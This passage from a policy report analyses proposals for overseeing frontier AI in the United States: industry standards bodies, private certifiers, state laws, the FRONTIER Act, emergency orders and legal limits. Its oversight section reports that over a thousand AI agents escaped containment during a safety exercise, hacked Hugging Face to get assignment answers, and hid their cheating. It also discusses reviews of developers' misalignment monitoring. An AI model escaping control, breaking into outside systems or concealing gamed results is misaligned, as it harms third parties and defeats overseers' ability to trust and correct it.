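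On 14 July, Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, set out a plan for a standards body that would work roughly as follows:

1. The body picks a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and decides what scores make a model "Frontier-class". It raises the bar as models improve.
2. Developers of such models voluntarily submit them for review up to 30 days before release. The body tests whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether it tries to get round its safeguards, and whether it shows signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
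3. The body updates its tests, perhaps every three months. Developers advise on them at first, but later the body writes "held-out" tests that developers do not see in advance.
4. Once the tests have proved effective and robust, a model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

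Unlike Anthropic's framework, the first step would cover small developers with powerful models. But whoever sets the scores would also decide which companies the rules cover. Thomas would give that decision to the government supervisor, because established developers would want a boundary that suited them.

The second step sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer could hand over its model two days before launch and still follow the plan. A binding version would also need a minimum period.

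Held-out tests keep their questions secret from developers, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them without making it any safer. This matters most once passing is compulsory and failing can cost a company billions of dollars.

Hassabis's plan would start with less oversight than Anthropic or OpenAI proposed, but its fourth step would require models to be approved before release, which neither company asked for. This requirement would also apply to foreign and open models.

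The slowdown is the vaguest part of the proposal because Hassabis does not say what would trigger it or who would decide. Competitors who agree to hold back their products also risk breaking antitrust law, so Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for cooperation on safety.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). Thomas thinks the governors need good judgment and experience challenging powerful companies more than academic distinction. That seems right, because the staff would design the tests and the board would have to stand by the results, even when they kept a rival's or a friend's best product off the market.

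Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* had proposed a milder version in June 2026, called a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. At first, outside auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework, but they could not object that the framework was too weak. The developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditors finished their report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Audits against common standards would come later. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects more broadly that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

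### The Bessent plan and its reception

The public knows the administration's version only through anonymous sources, who told Bloomberg that the new regulator would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints the story, says the plan would let Wall Street firms and AI developers set safety standards together. The firms wanted to reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the developers wanted more consistent treatment after the events of June. It was unclear what tests the regulator would run, who would fund it, or what the SEC would do. Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, and a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation later stalled.

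The SEC is an odd choice of supervisor because, as Thomas points out, it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological threats, though it has more experience of overseeing such organisations than any other agency. He would instead build the supervisor from part of CAISI and keep it in the Commerce Department. Clearances matter because an AI body's examinations would produce national security secrets, unlike FINRA's. The Council on Foreign Relations article, one of whose authors was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's top targets for spies.

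Hassabis's idea won unusually wide support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, among its endorsers. Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. David Sacks, who usually opposes regulation of technology, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also names Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican, as a supporter.

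One critic, the technology analyst Carmi Levy, called the proposal a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry that would race ahead regardless of harm. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner said that self-regulation creates conflicts of interest and that most technology companies are not capable of it. His second point applies less to a supervised body, because its examiners would not work for the companies they examined. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could be part of AI oversight, but only one part. His main concern is that lawmakers might lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors.

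Developers had just seen the government hold back two companies' models, so they had good reason to approve of predictable rules, even strict ones. They may also have approved because they expected a body they paid for to be more lenient than a government department. FINRA's record is the best available evidence on whether industry-funded bodies are more lenient.

### FINRA's record

FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" to warn investors about them. It labeled no firms in the first year, so the power did little for investors in that time. SLCG Economic Consulting, whose study Kahn reports, found at least 13 firms that should have had the label, judging by upheld customer complaints, regulatory incidents, and links to brokers from expelled firms. Those 13 are about 0.4% of FINRA's 3,200 member firms, but the label was meant for a group that small. SLCG advises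 law firms on securities lawsuits, so it is not neutral, and FINRA may have known things about some of the 13 that the public did not.

Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, says its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to spend enough on compliance. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, a record at the time and about 6% of its parent company's revenue the year before. For a banking group with revenue of $150 billion, the same fine would be about 0.04%. A fixed fine would probably deter the largest AI developers as little as it would that banking group, so an effective penalty would have to grow with revenue or stop the company from selling a product.

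FINRA has been tougher on dishonest individuals. *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars* (Tierney, 2024) used FINRA's public records on brokers to study its most severe punishment, a ban from the industry, and found that in disciplinary cases FINRA had used bans mainly for open dishonesty and harm to investors. However, whistleblowers say FINRA does little about problem brokers at the largest firms, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect.

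An AI body would find it harder to punish its members than FINRA does. When FINRA expels a brokerage, customers can choose from thousands of others. An AI body with five members would remove a fifth of the frontier industry by expelling one, and perhaps a supplier the government relied on, and the developer would know this. Thomas suggests that employees who sign off a company's safety tests should need a personal licence from the body. The body could then revoke the licence of anyone who signed a false report without shutting down the company, much as FINRA bars individual brokers.

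Thomas also argues that developers will want the body to examine their rivals, since any rule burdens some of them more than others. This is plausible for a rule that hurts only one company. But five companies that deal with one another for years might learn to be lenient with each other.

His main protection against capture is the board, where independent governors would outnumber the industry's by two or three. Each new independent governor would need approval from a majority of the existing independents and a majority of the industry's governors. This rule should select governors whom developers respect, but it would also let the industry block anyone it thought too strict. A designer more worried about capture than about the industry's goodwill would drop the industry's veto.

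### Ball's competing certifiers

Under Hassabis's plan, one body would test every frontier model. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) instead proposes that several bodies compete for the work. A legislature would set up a commission to license private certifiers, each of which would publish its own safety and security standards. Developers could choose one certifier or none. Each certifier would audit its clients every year and could withdraw certification from any that fell short of its standards.

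A certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation over wrongful harm) that arise from other people's misuse of its model. If a fraudster used the developer's chatbot to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could sue the fraudster but not the developer. She could still sue the developer if the model had escaped from the developer's own test system and stolen her money. The developer would also lose its protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

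A developer that failed Hassabis's eventual test could not sell its model. Ball's plan would let developers refuse certification and still sell their models, but they would risk being sued. Ball argues that courts are bad at setting standards for a technology with so many uses. He notes that nobody sues the telephone company when a swindler uses the phone, and that AI has far more possible misuses than the telephone.

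The cost falls on people like the pensioner, who will rarely recover much from a fraudster. Ball suggests softer versions, such as limiting the protection to incidents that cause less than $500 million of property damage, or having courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. Under any version, developers would have little reason to submit to an audit if they expected courts to rarely hold them responsible for their customers' misuse anyway.

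### How competition could raise or lower standards

Competition could make certifiers better. One might invent a cheaper test that finds more flaws, and another might specialise in models whose weights are public. Certifiers would also have a reason to keep costs down, which a single regulator often lacks. A bank choosing an AI supplier might pay more for a model with a strict certifier's approval.

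But developers choose the certifier, and they may prefer a lenient one. Ball proposes a collective penalty. If a certifier negligently ignores its clients' failures, the commission can revoke its licence, and all its clients lose their protection at once, including those that did nothing wrong. Careful companies would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

Suppose, for illustration, that a strict certifier costs a developer $50 million a year, a lenient one costs $10 million, and the developer would lose $2 billion if its certifier lost its licence and its protection ended. The lenient certifier saves the developer $40 million a year, which is 2% of $2 billion. The developer should therefore pay for the strict certifier only if the lenient one's chance of losing its licence in a given year is more than two percentage points higher than the strict one's. The commission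 has to revoke licences often enough for developers to take the threat seriously.

Revoking a lenient certifier's licence would be hard if most of the industry used it, because several major companies would immediately be exposed to lawsuits and would all lobby against the decision. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and wants the commission to keep it for serious misconduct, which makes revocation less likely. The commission would also usually act after the harm had occurred. The plan needs a milder penalty too, such as barring a certifier from taking new clients.

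The Cato Institute instead suggests dividing certification among private bodies that specialise in particular dangers. The federal cybersecurity agency would supervise those that test for cyber risks, and the health department would supervise those that test for biological risks. CAISI would set a minimum standard that certifiers could compete to exceed but could not undercut. Developers might still try to get their models classified under whichever body seemed easiest to satisfy.

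Stock exchanges, which are self-regulatory organisations supervised by the SEC, already compete in a similar way because companies choose where to list their shares. At the start of December, the Long-Term Stock Exchange asked the SEC to approve AI safety standards that would require yearly independent examinations and public reports on companies' AI safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). But an exchange's listing standards bind only the companies that list there, and Anthropic chose to list on Nasdaq.

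### Speed, expertise and the need for a supervisor

The best argument for a self-regulatory organisation is that it could keep up with AI. A private body could change its tests in the few months between one frontier model and the next, while a federal agency that had to publish a draft rule and take comments probably could not. The private body could also pay the salaries that AI experts earn elsewhere, and would not depend on Congress for its yearly budget.

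Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same freedoms, but says it never has, whereas it has repeatedly approved self-regulatory organisations, including for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. An existing department could also supervise such a body, which would avoid the years it could take to set up a new independent agency.

Some of this speed would disappear in practice. Thomas expects an industry body to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop, unless someone pushes it. He would let the supervisor demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the body's response was inadequate. But a supervisor can make that threat only if it has enough experts to write a good rule, so the government would still have to build much of the expertise the private body was supposed to supply.

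The Constitution limits how much power Congress can give a private body without government control, but the Cato Institute points out that each added approval or appeal brings back some of the delay self-regulation was meant to avoid. It proposes matching the procedure to the stakes. The private body could update a test or order a routine audit by itself, but a decision to block a model would need prompt review by a public agency. This would avoid most of the delay and make a public official responsible for the decisions that do the most damage if they are wrong.

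### From voluntary to mandatory review

Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026. In September, however, the White House settled for its voluntary industry accord without penalties, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

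Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who leads the non-profit safety group LawZero, had foreseen the risk that voluntary review would stay voluntary. He told Kahn that he understood the practical case for starting that way, but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the body's standards. Hassabis wrote only that mandatory review "could quickly follow" once the tests had been shown to work. He gave no date and did not say who would decide.

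FINRA's history supports Bengio's argument. Congress authorised self-regulation for brokers outside the exchanges in 1938, but did not generally require them to join a self-regulatory organisation until 1983. If AI regulation had a similar 45-year gap, developers could release many models before they had to join such a body.

Sacks worried that the voluntary reviews in the spring executive order might one day become mandatory, even after officials had rewritten a draft to forbid mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought this unlikely under Trump and described voluntary review as the most the administration would accept. The September accord suggests they were right, at least until the new Congress meets.

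Secrecy makes the transition harder. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish its voluntary framework for reviewing models and would share the details only with potential participants. If the tests stay secret, outsiders cannot judge whether they are effective enough to become compulsory. Some tests must stay secret because their questions are useless once developers have seen them, but the government could still publish how often a test missed a danger discovered after release.

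With a fixed timetable, the tests may not be ready by the chosen date. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Benchmarks quickly become too easy, and a certificate means little if the model changes after the test. If Congress made passing the tests compulsory too early, it could ban harmless models and approve dangerous ones.

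Congress could deal with this by setting separate dates for submitting models and for passing the tests. It might require every frontier developer to start submitting its models one year after the law took effect, because testers need access even when their tests are imperfect. The requirement to pass could start a year later for each test that CAISI had publicly declared reliable. If CAISI thought a test was not ready, it would have to explain why and set a new date.

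The Washington Examiner article also proposes that any compulsory scheme end after five years unless Congress votes to renew it. That would force lawmakers to check whether the body had become a cartel for the largest developers. However, those developers could then escape regulation by persuading Congress to let the scheme expire.

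## Powers to inspect, correct and stop developers

An overseer that finds a dangerous model can act only if the law gives it a suitable power. Legislatures can choose from eight main powers, ranging from receiving reports to stopping development altogether.

The European Union's AI Act already grants most of these powers. The most detailed U.S. bill is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI. These laws and bills rarely set a general standard of proof, so the third column of the table gives a suggested one.

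| Power | Purpose | Proof it should need | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | Learning about accidents and new risks | None, since every large developer should report | EU AI Act; California, New York and Illinois laws |
| Demand documents | Checking that reports are complete | A written reason tied to a legal duty | EU AI Act; FRONTIER Act |
| Test models | Finding out what a model can do and whether its safeguards work | None for routine tests of frontier models | EU AI Act; Hawley's bill |
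| Enter premises | Checking security and finding concealed records | None for routine visits, but a judge's warrant for a search | A November 2026 proposal for resident examiners |
| Order a correction | Fixing a fault while the product stays on sale | A written finding that names the fault | EU AI Act; partly the FRONTIER Act |
| Fine | Making a violation cost more than compliance | A violation proved to a judge or another independent decision-maker | EU AI Act; state laws; most federal bills |
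| Suspend a release | Preventing harm while experts examine the model | Evidence of serious danger from this model with its safeguards on | EU AI Act; FRONTIER Act |
| Stop development | Preventing theft, escape or misuse inside the company | Evidence that the model is dangerous even before release | FRONTIER Act; Sanders and Casar's bill |

The more damage a mistake would do, the more evidence an oversight body should need before it acts. An unnecessary report takes up some of a developer's staff time, whereas the June order against Fable 5 left Anthropic's customers without its best model for nearly three weeks. A mistaken order to stop development could make a company lose its place at the frontier.

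### Laws that are already on the books

The European Commission's AI Office has more of these powers than any American overseer. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The office can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a Europe-wide risk, it can test the model through remote access or examine the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the rules for general-purpose models give the office no express power to search a developer's premises or forbid training, and little power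 over a model that a company uses only internally.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws, all based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law gives no official the power to test a model or take it off the market.

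New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar reporting duties and also protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

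These laws differ much more in their fines than in their reporting rules. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. A California fine would therefore matter to such a company mainly because of the bad publicity.

California may go further. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that on 18 November the state published recommendations that include baseline safety standards set by the state. The recommendations are not yet law.

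### The federal bills

| Bill | Responsible office | Trigger | Strongest power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | A developer has an advanced AI system | Compulsory testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
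| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A new under secretary of commerce | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, with extra duties for larger companies | Suspending development, internal use or release | Sent to two House committees in July 2026 |
| "Kill switch" bill | Homeland Security Department | Certain emergencies | Ordering a shutdown | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new cabinet-level agency | Superintelligence, or advanced development before rules exist | Banning systems and supervising their destruction | Announced in September 2026 |

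Obernolte and Trahan published the 269-page Great American AI Act as a draft for comment. Its main safety rule would require large developers to publish how they identify and manage catastrophic risks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Seven weeks later, the two introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

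The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report when it releases a model. A developer is "large" if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they followed it. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. These developers must hire a licensed third-party evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

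At least every six months, the evaluator sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over the findings before officials see them, which it could do under Google's plan. The developer has 14 days to tell the evaluator how it will correct any faults. The bill does not itself require the developer to make the recommended corrections, though the under secretary might require this by regulation.

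The coverage rules have two weaknesses. A laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors but sold nothing would fall outside the upper tiers, however dangerous its models were, because the bill requires both revenue and spending. The under secretary can raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though a fixed computing threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models as training methods improve.

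The bill also sets an unusual standard for adequate safeguards. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a large enough benefit could excuse a considerable danger. An evaluator would have to estimate both. Khan, writing about OpenAI's blueprint, points out that policymakers are relying on methods that do not yet exist to evaluate severe risks, and this bill has the same problem.

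Two other proposals are less developed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, bring in outside reviewers, and leave states free to adopt stricter rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell has published a framework for frontier AI. Londono argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces the patchwork of state rules.

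Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is the most severe proposal. It would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The bill defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet this definition, and a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison needs a clearer one. The pause would also reward delay, because a slow agency would keep the whole industry stopped, whereas under OpenAI's plan it would let a model go on sale untested.

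### The case for narrower duties

Some people think the law should make developers disclose more but should not let any official stop them. Anthropic proposed a law of this kind in 2025, before it called for an agency with power over releases. Companies would publish their safety framework and certify that they followed it. The law would forbid intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, and an attorney general could seek penalties for material violations. A company would have 30 days to correct a violation.

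Ball has also drafted a statute that would set uniform national duties for developers and leave the use of AI to general state laws, such as those on consumer protection, contracts and crime. Many of these laws already apply to AI. Using a chatbot to break into a bank is a crime whether or not Congress regulates the chatbot, and a company that lies to customers about its safety tests may be liable for deception. This approach also avoids detailed technical rules while the tests are poor.

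In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal rules, because companies decide how much to disclose.

General laws also apply mostly after harm has occurred. A thirty-day correction period is reasonable for a missing document but too long for a dangerous model.

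Narrow duties may be enough for ordinary risks, and they give officials time to learn. But as the June letter showed, the government would still intervene in emergencies even if the law gave it no emergency power. People who want limited government therefore have a reason to support a carefully defined power to stop a model.

### What an overseer can find out

Every other power an agency has depends on its access to information. If investigators discover one in ten hidden incidents, a $1 million fine costs a developer an average of only $100,000 per hidden incident. An agency that has to justify a suspension in writing also needs evidence, and the developer holds most of it.

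Some dangers arise where customers cannot see them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating. This break-in had an outside victim, but if the agents had escaped only into OpenAI's own systems, the public might have had to rely on the company to disclose it.

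METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has shown how much outsiders can learn when a developer voluntarily gives them access. It published two reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The first, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered the company's claim that misalignment, meaning its models' pursuit of unintended goals, posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

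The second review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up.

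Anthropic let METR see information that few companies show to outsiders. Its reason for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would interest every rival. But Anthropic also decided what the public could read, and a reader who saw only the public evidence would have overrated its monitoring.

The FRONTIER Act offers a better arrangement because it would protect real secrets without leaving the company to judge its own redactions. A very large developer would have to give its evaluator unredacted records and access to its staff and systems, and the evaluator would have to report any serious limit on that access. The company could still remove trade secrets and security details from the public version of the report, but the under secretary could read the full version. If a federal or participating state attorney general considered a redaction too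 broad, the under secretary would have 30 days to review it.

An overseer also has to know what to ask for. In October Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). METR's second review is a good argument for this, because a company whose research suddenly speeds up may produce a dangerous model before its next six-monthly report.

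A third option is to put examiners inside the companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) compares this with the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in contractors' factories, and with the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. A resident examiner can watch a decision being made and ask about it the same day. But she may come to share the company's view of the risks after working with the same people every day, so the agency should move its examiners between companies every year or two.

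### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees often know about a danger before evaluators do. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

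The three fired researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that OpenAI said it objected to how communication with METR was handled, but that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

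Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids sharing. But when access is voluntary, the company writes the policy, investigates the breach and chooses the punishment. If the law entitled the evaluator to the information, an employee who supplied it would be helping the company comply.

Existing whistleblower laws may not cover such a case. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) describes SB 53 as protecting people who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models, but the statute protects safety staff when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to act. It does not mention private evaluators like METR. The Great American AI Act draft included whistleblower protections, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced has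 none.

Congress could close this gap by protecting employees who give relevant information to a licensed evaluator. Companies would reasonably object if the law let staff send trade secrets to anyone who claimed to be testing AI. A licence would address most of that concern, because it could require the evaluator to keep the information confidential.

### Emergency orders

Sometimes an official has to act before the evidence is complete. The usual solution is to allow a strong order on weaker proof, but only for a short time. The FRONTIER Act would work like this:

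1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary decision that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and issues a provisional order restricting its development, internal use or release. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing within the department. The secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
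3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
4. To continue the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times, with new findings each time.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

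A company that violated an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and an individual who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to 10 years. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

This is a great improvement on the letter to Anthropic, which gave no details of the security concern. The developer would see the evidence, and the order would have to state what would end it. Congress would receive a copy within three days. But apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it. Commerce could therefore keep a model offline for 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was offline, then let the order lapse without defending it to a judge. Commerce would not have to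 publish the provisional order. Congress should let a court lift a provisional order after a week or two if the secretary cannot produce credible evidence.

The secretary would have to consult the under secretary, the department's AI specialist, but could ignore the advice. That is risky when the secretary is a political appointee whom the president can dismiss. The under secretary's written opinion should go to Congress with the order, so members know when a secretary has overruled the experts.

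The definition of an emergency is fairly strict. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that the government would learn about many incidents but could act only on large ones. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI would have had to report the loss of control within 72 hours, but Commerce could have suspended the agents only by showing that they might soon do much greater damage. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill after that attack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

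The bill would also stop every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This responds to the complaint, made in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. But an administration could avoid the rule by giving another reason. The June letter cited export controls, and a future letter could do the same, citing concern about foreign access to the technology. A request like the one over GPT-5.6 would be even harder to prevent, because a company that agrees to it has no wish to sue.

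Other proposals would give emergency powers to different officials. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise a targeted power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Bureau of AI warns that such proposals don't make clear what evidence would trigger a shutdown or whether anyone has tested the procedure.

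An order restricting a model for particular users or uses works only if the developer can carry it out. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary issue such orders, which do much less harm than a complete shutdown. In June, Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone. To test whether developers can comply, an overseer could require each large developer to hold a yearly drill in which it blocks one group of users or one function on a test system and reports how long this took.

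## Legal limits on a United States regulator

A developer ordered to suspend a model can challenge the order in court, and rulings since 2024 have given companies several new grounds for doing so. If Congress ignored these rulings when designing an AI agency, the agency could lose its first important case.

An agency gets its power from a statute. It usually writes detailed rules under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and must answer the important public comments on a draft when it issues the final rule. The process often takes more than a year. The White House can hold up a draft, Congress can repeal a new rule with the president's signature, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency exceeded the statute, skipped a required step or gave poor reasons.

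The export law behind the June letter to Anthropic exempts the Commerce Department from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its requirements for public comment and the usual form of court review. A new AI agency would probably not have that exemption.

### Unclear statutes

From 1984 to 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider the agency's view but do not have to accept it.

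Suppose Congress regulated "frontier models" without defining them, and an agency applied the law to a small model that a start-up had trained on a larger model's answers. A judge could reject the agency's reading, even though the agency's engineers understood the model far better than she did.

Agencies still have considerable discretion after *Loper Bright*. Courts still defer to an agency's findings of fact and policy choices, and Congress can expressly authorize an agency to define a term. One of the Court's examples was a law that requires nuclear companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it by regulation. If a law on frontier models delegated a definition in the same way, the agency could update it without a new statute. Statutory words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" also give an agency some discretion.

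Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly authorised it. Judges are most suspicious when an agency claims to find a sweeping new power in an old law. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a 1977 emergency law, which lets the president "regulate" imports, did not let him impose tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

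The ordinary reading is more useful for people drafting an AI law. The 1977 law uses nine verbs to describe what the president may do, including "investigate", "block" and "prohibit". The Court inferred from this specific list that Congress would have mentioned tariffs if it had meant to allow them. An AI law that listed testing, reporting and fines but not suspension would be open to the same argument. Congress can avoid this problem by naming each power it means to grant, as the FRONTIER Act does with suspension.

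### Power in private hands

A self-regulatory organisation like the one Hassabis proposed would face a different objection under the private nondelegation doctrine, which allows a private body to help regulate an industry only if public officials supervise it.

The leading case on FINRA, *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), began when FINRA tried to expel a brokerage through a fast-track procedure. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or Alpine's time to request a review had run out, according to Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling Continued Challenges to FINRA Authority*. Otherwise the firm could have gone out of business before any public official reviewed its case. The ruling was narrow and preliminary, and it let FINRA continue the hearing. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024)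 reports that one judge, Justin Walker, would have stopped the whole proceeding because he thought FINRA's general approach to enforcement violated the doctrine.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues*, the court also suggested in a footnote that barring an individual might differ from expelling a firm. This distinction would help Thomas's plan to license the employees who sign off on safety tests, because the private body might be able to act against them more quickly than against their company.

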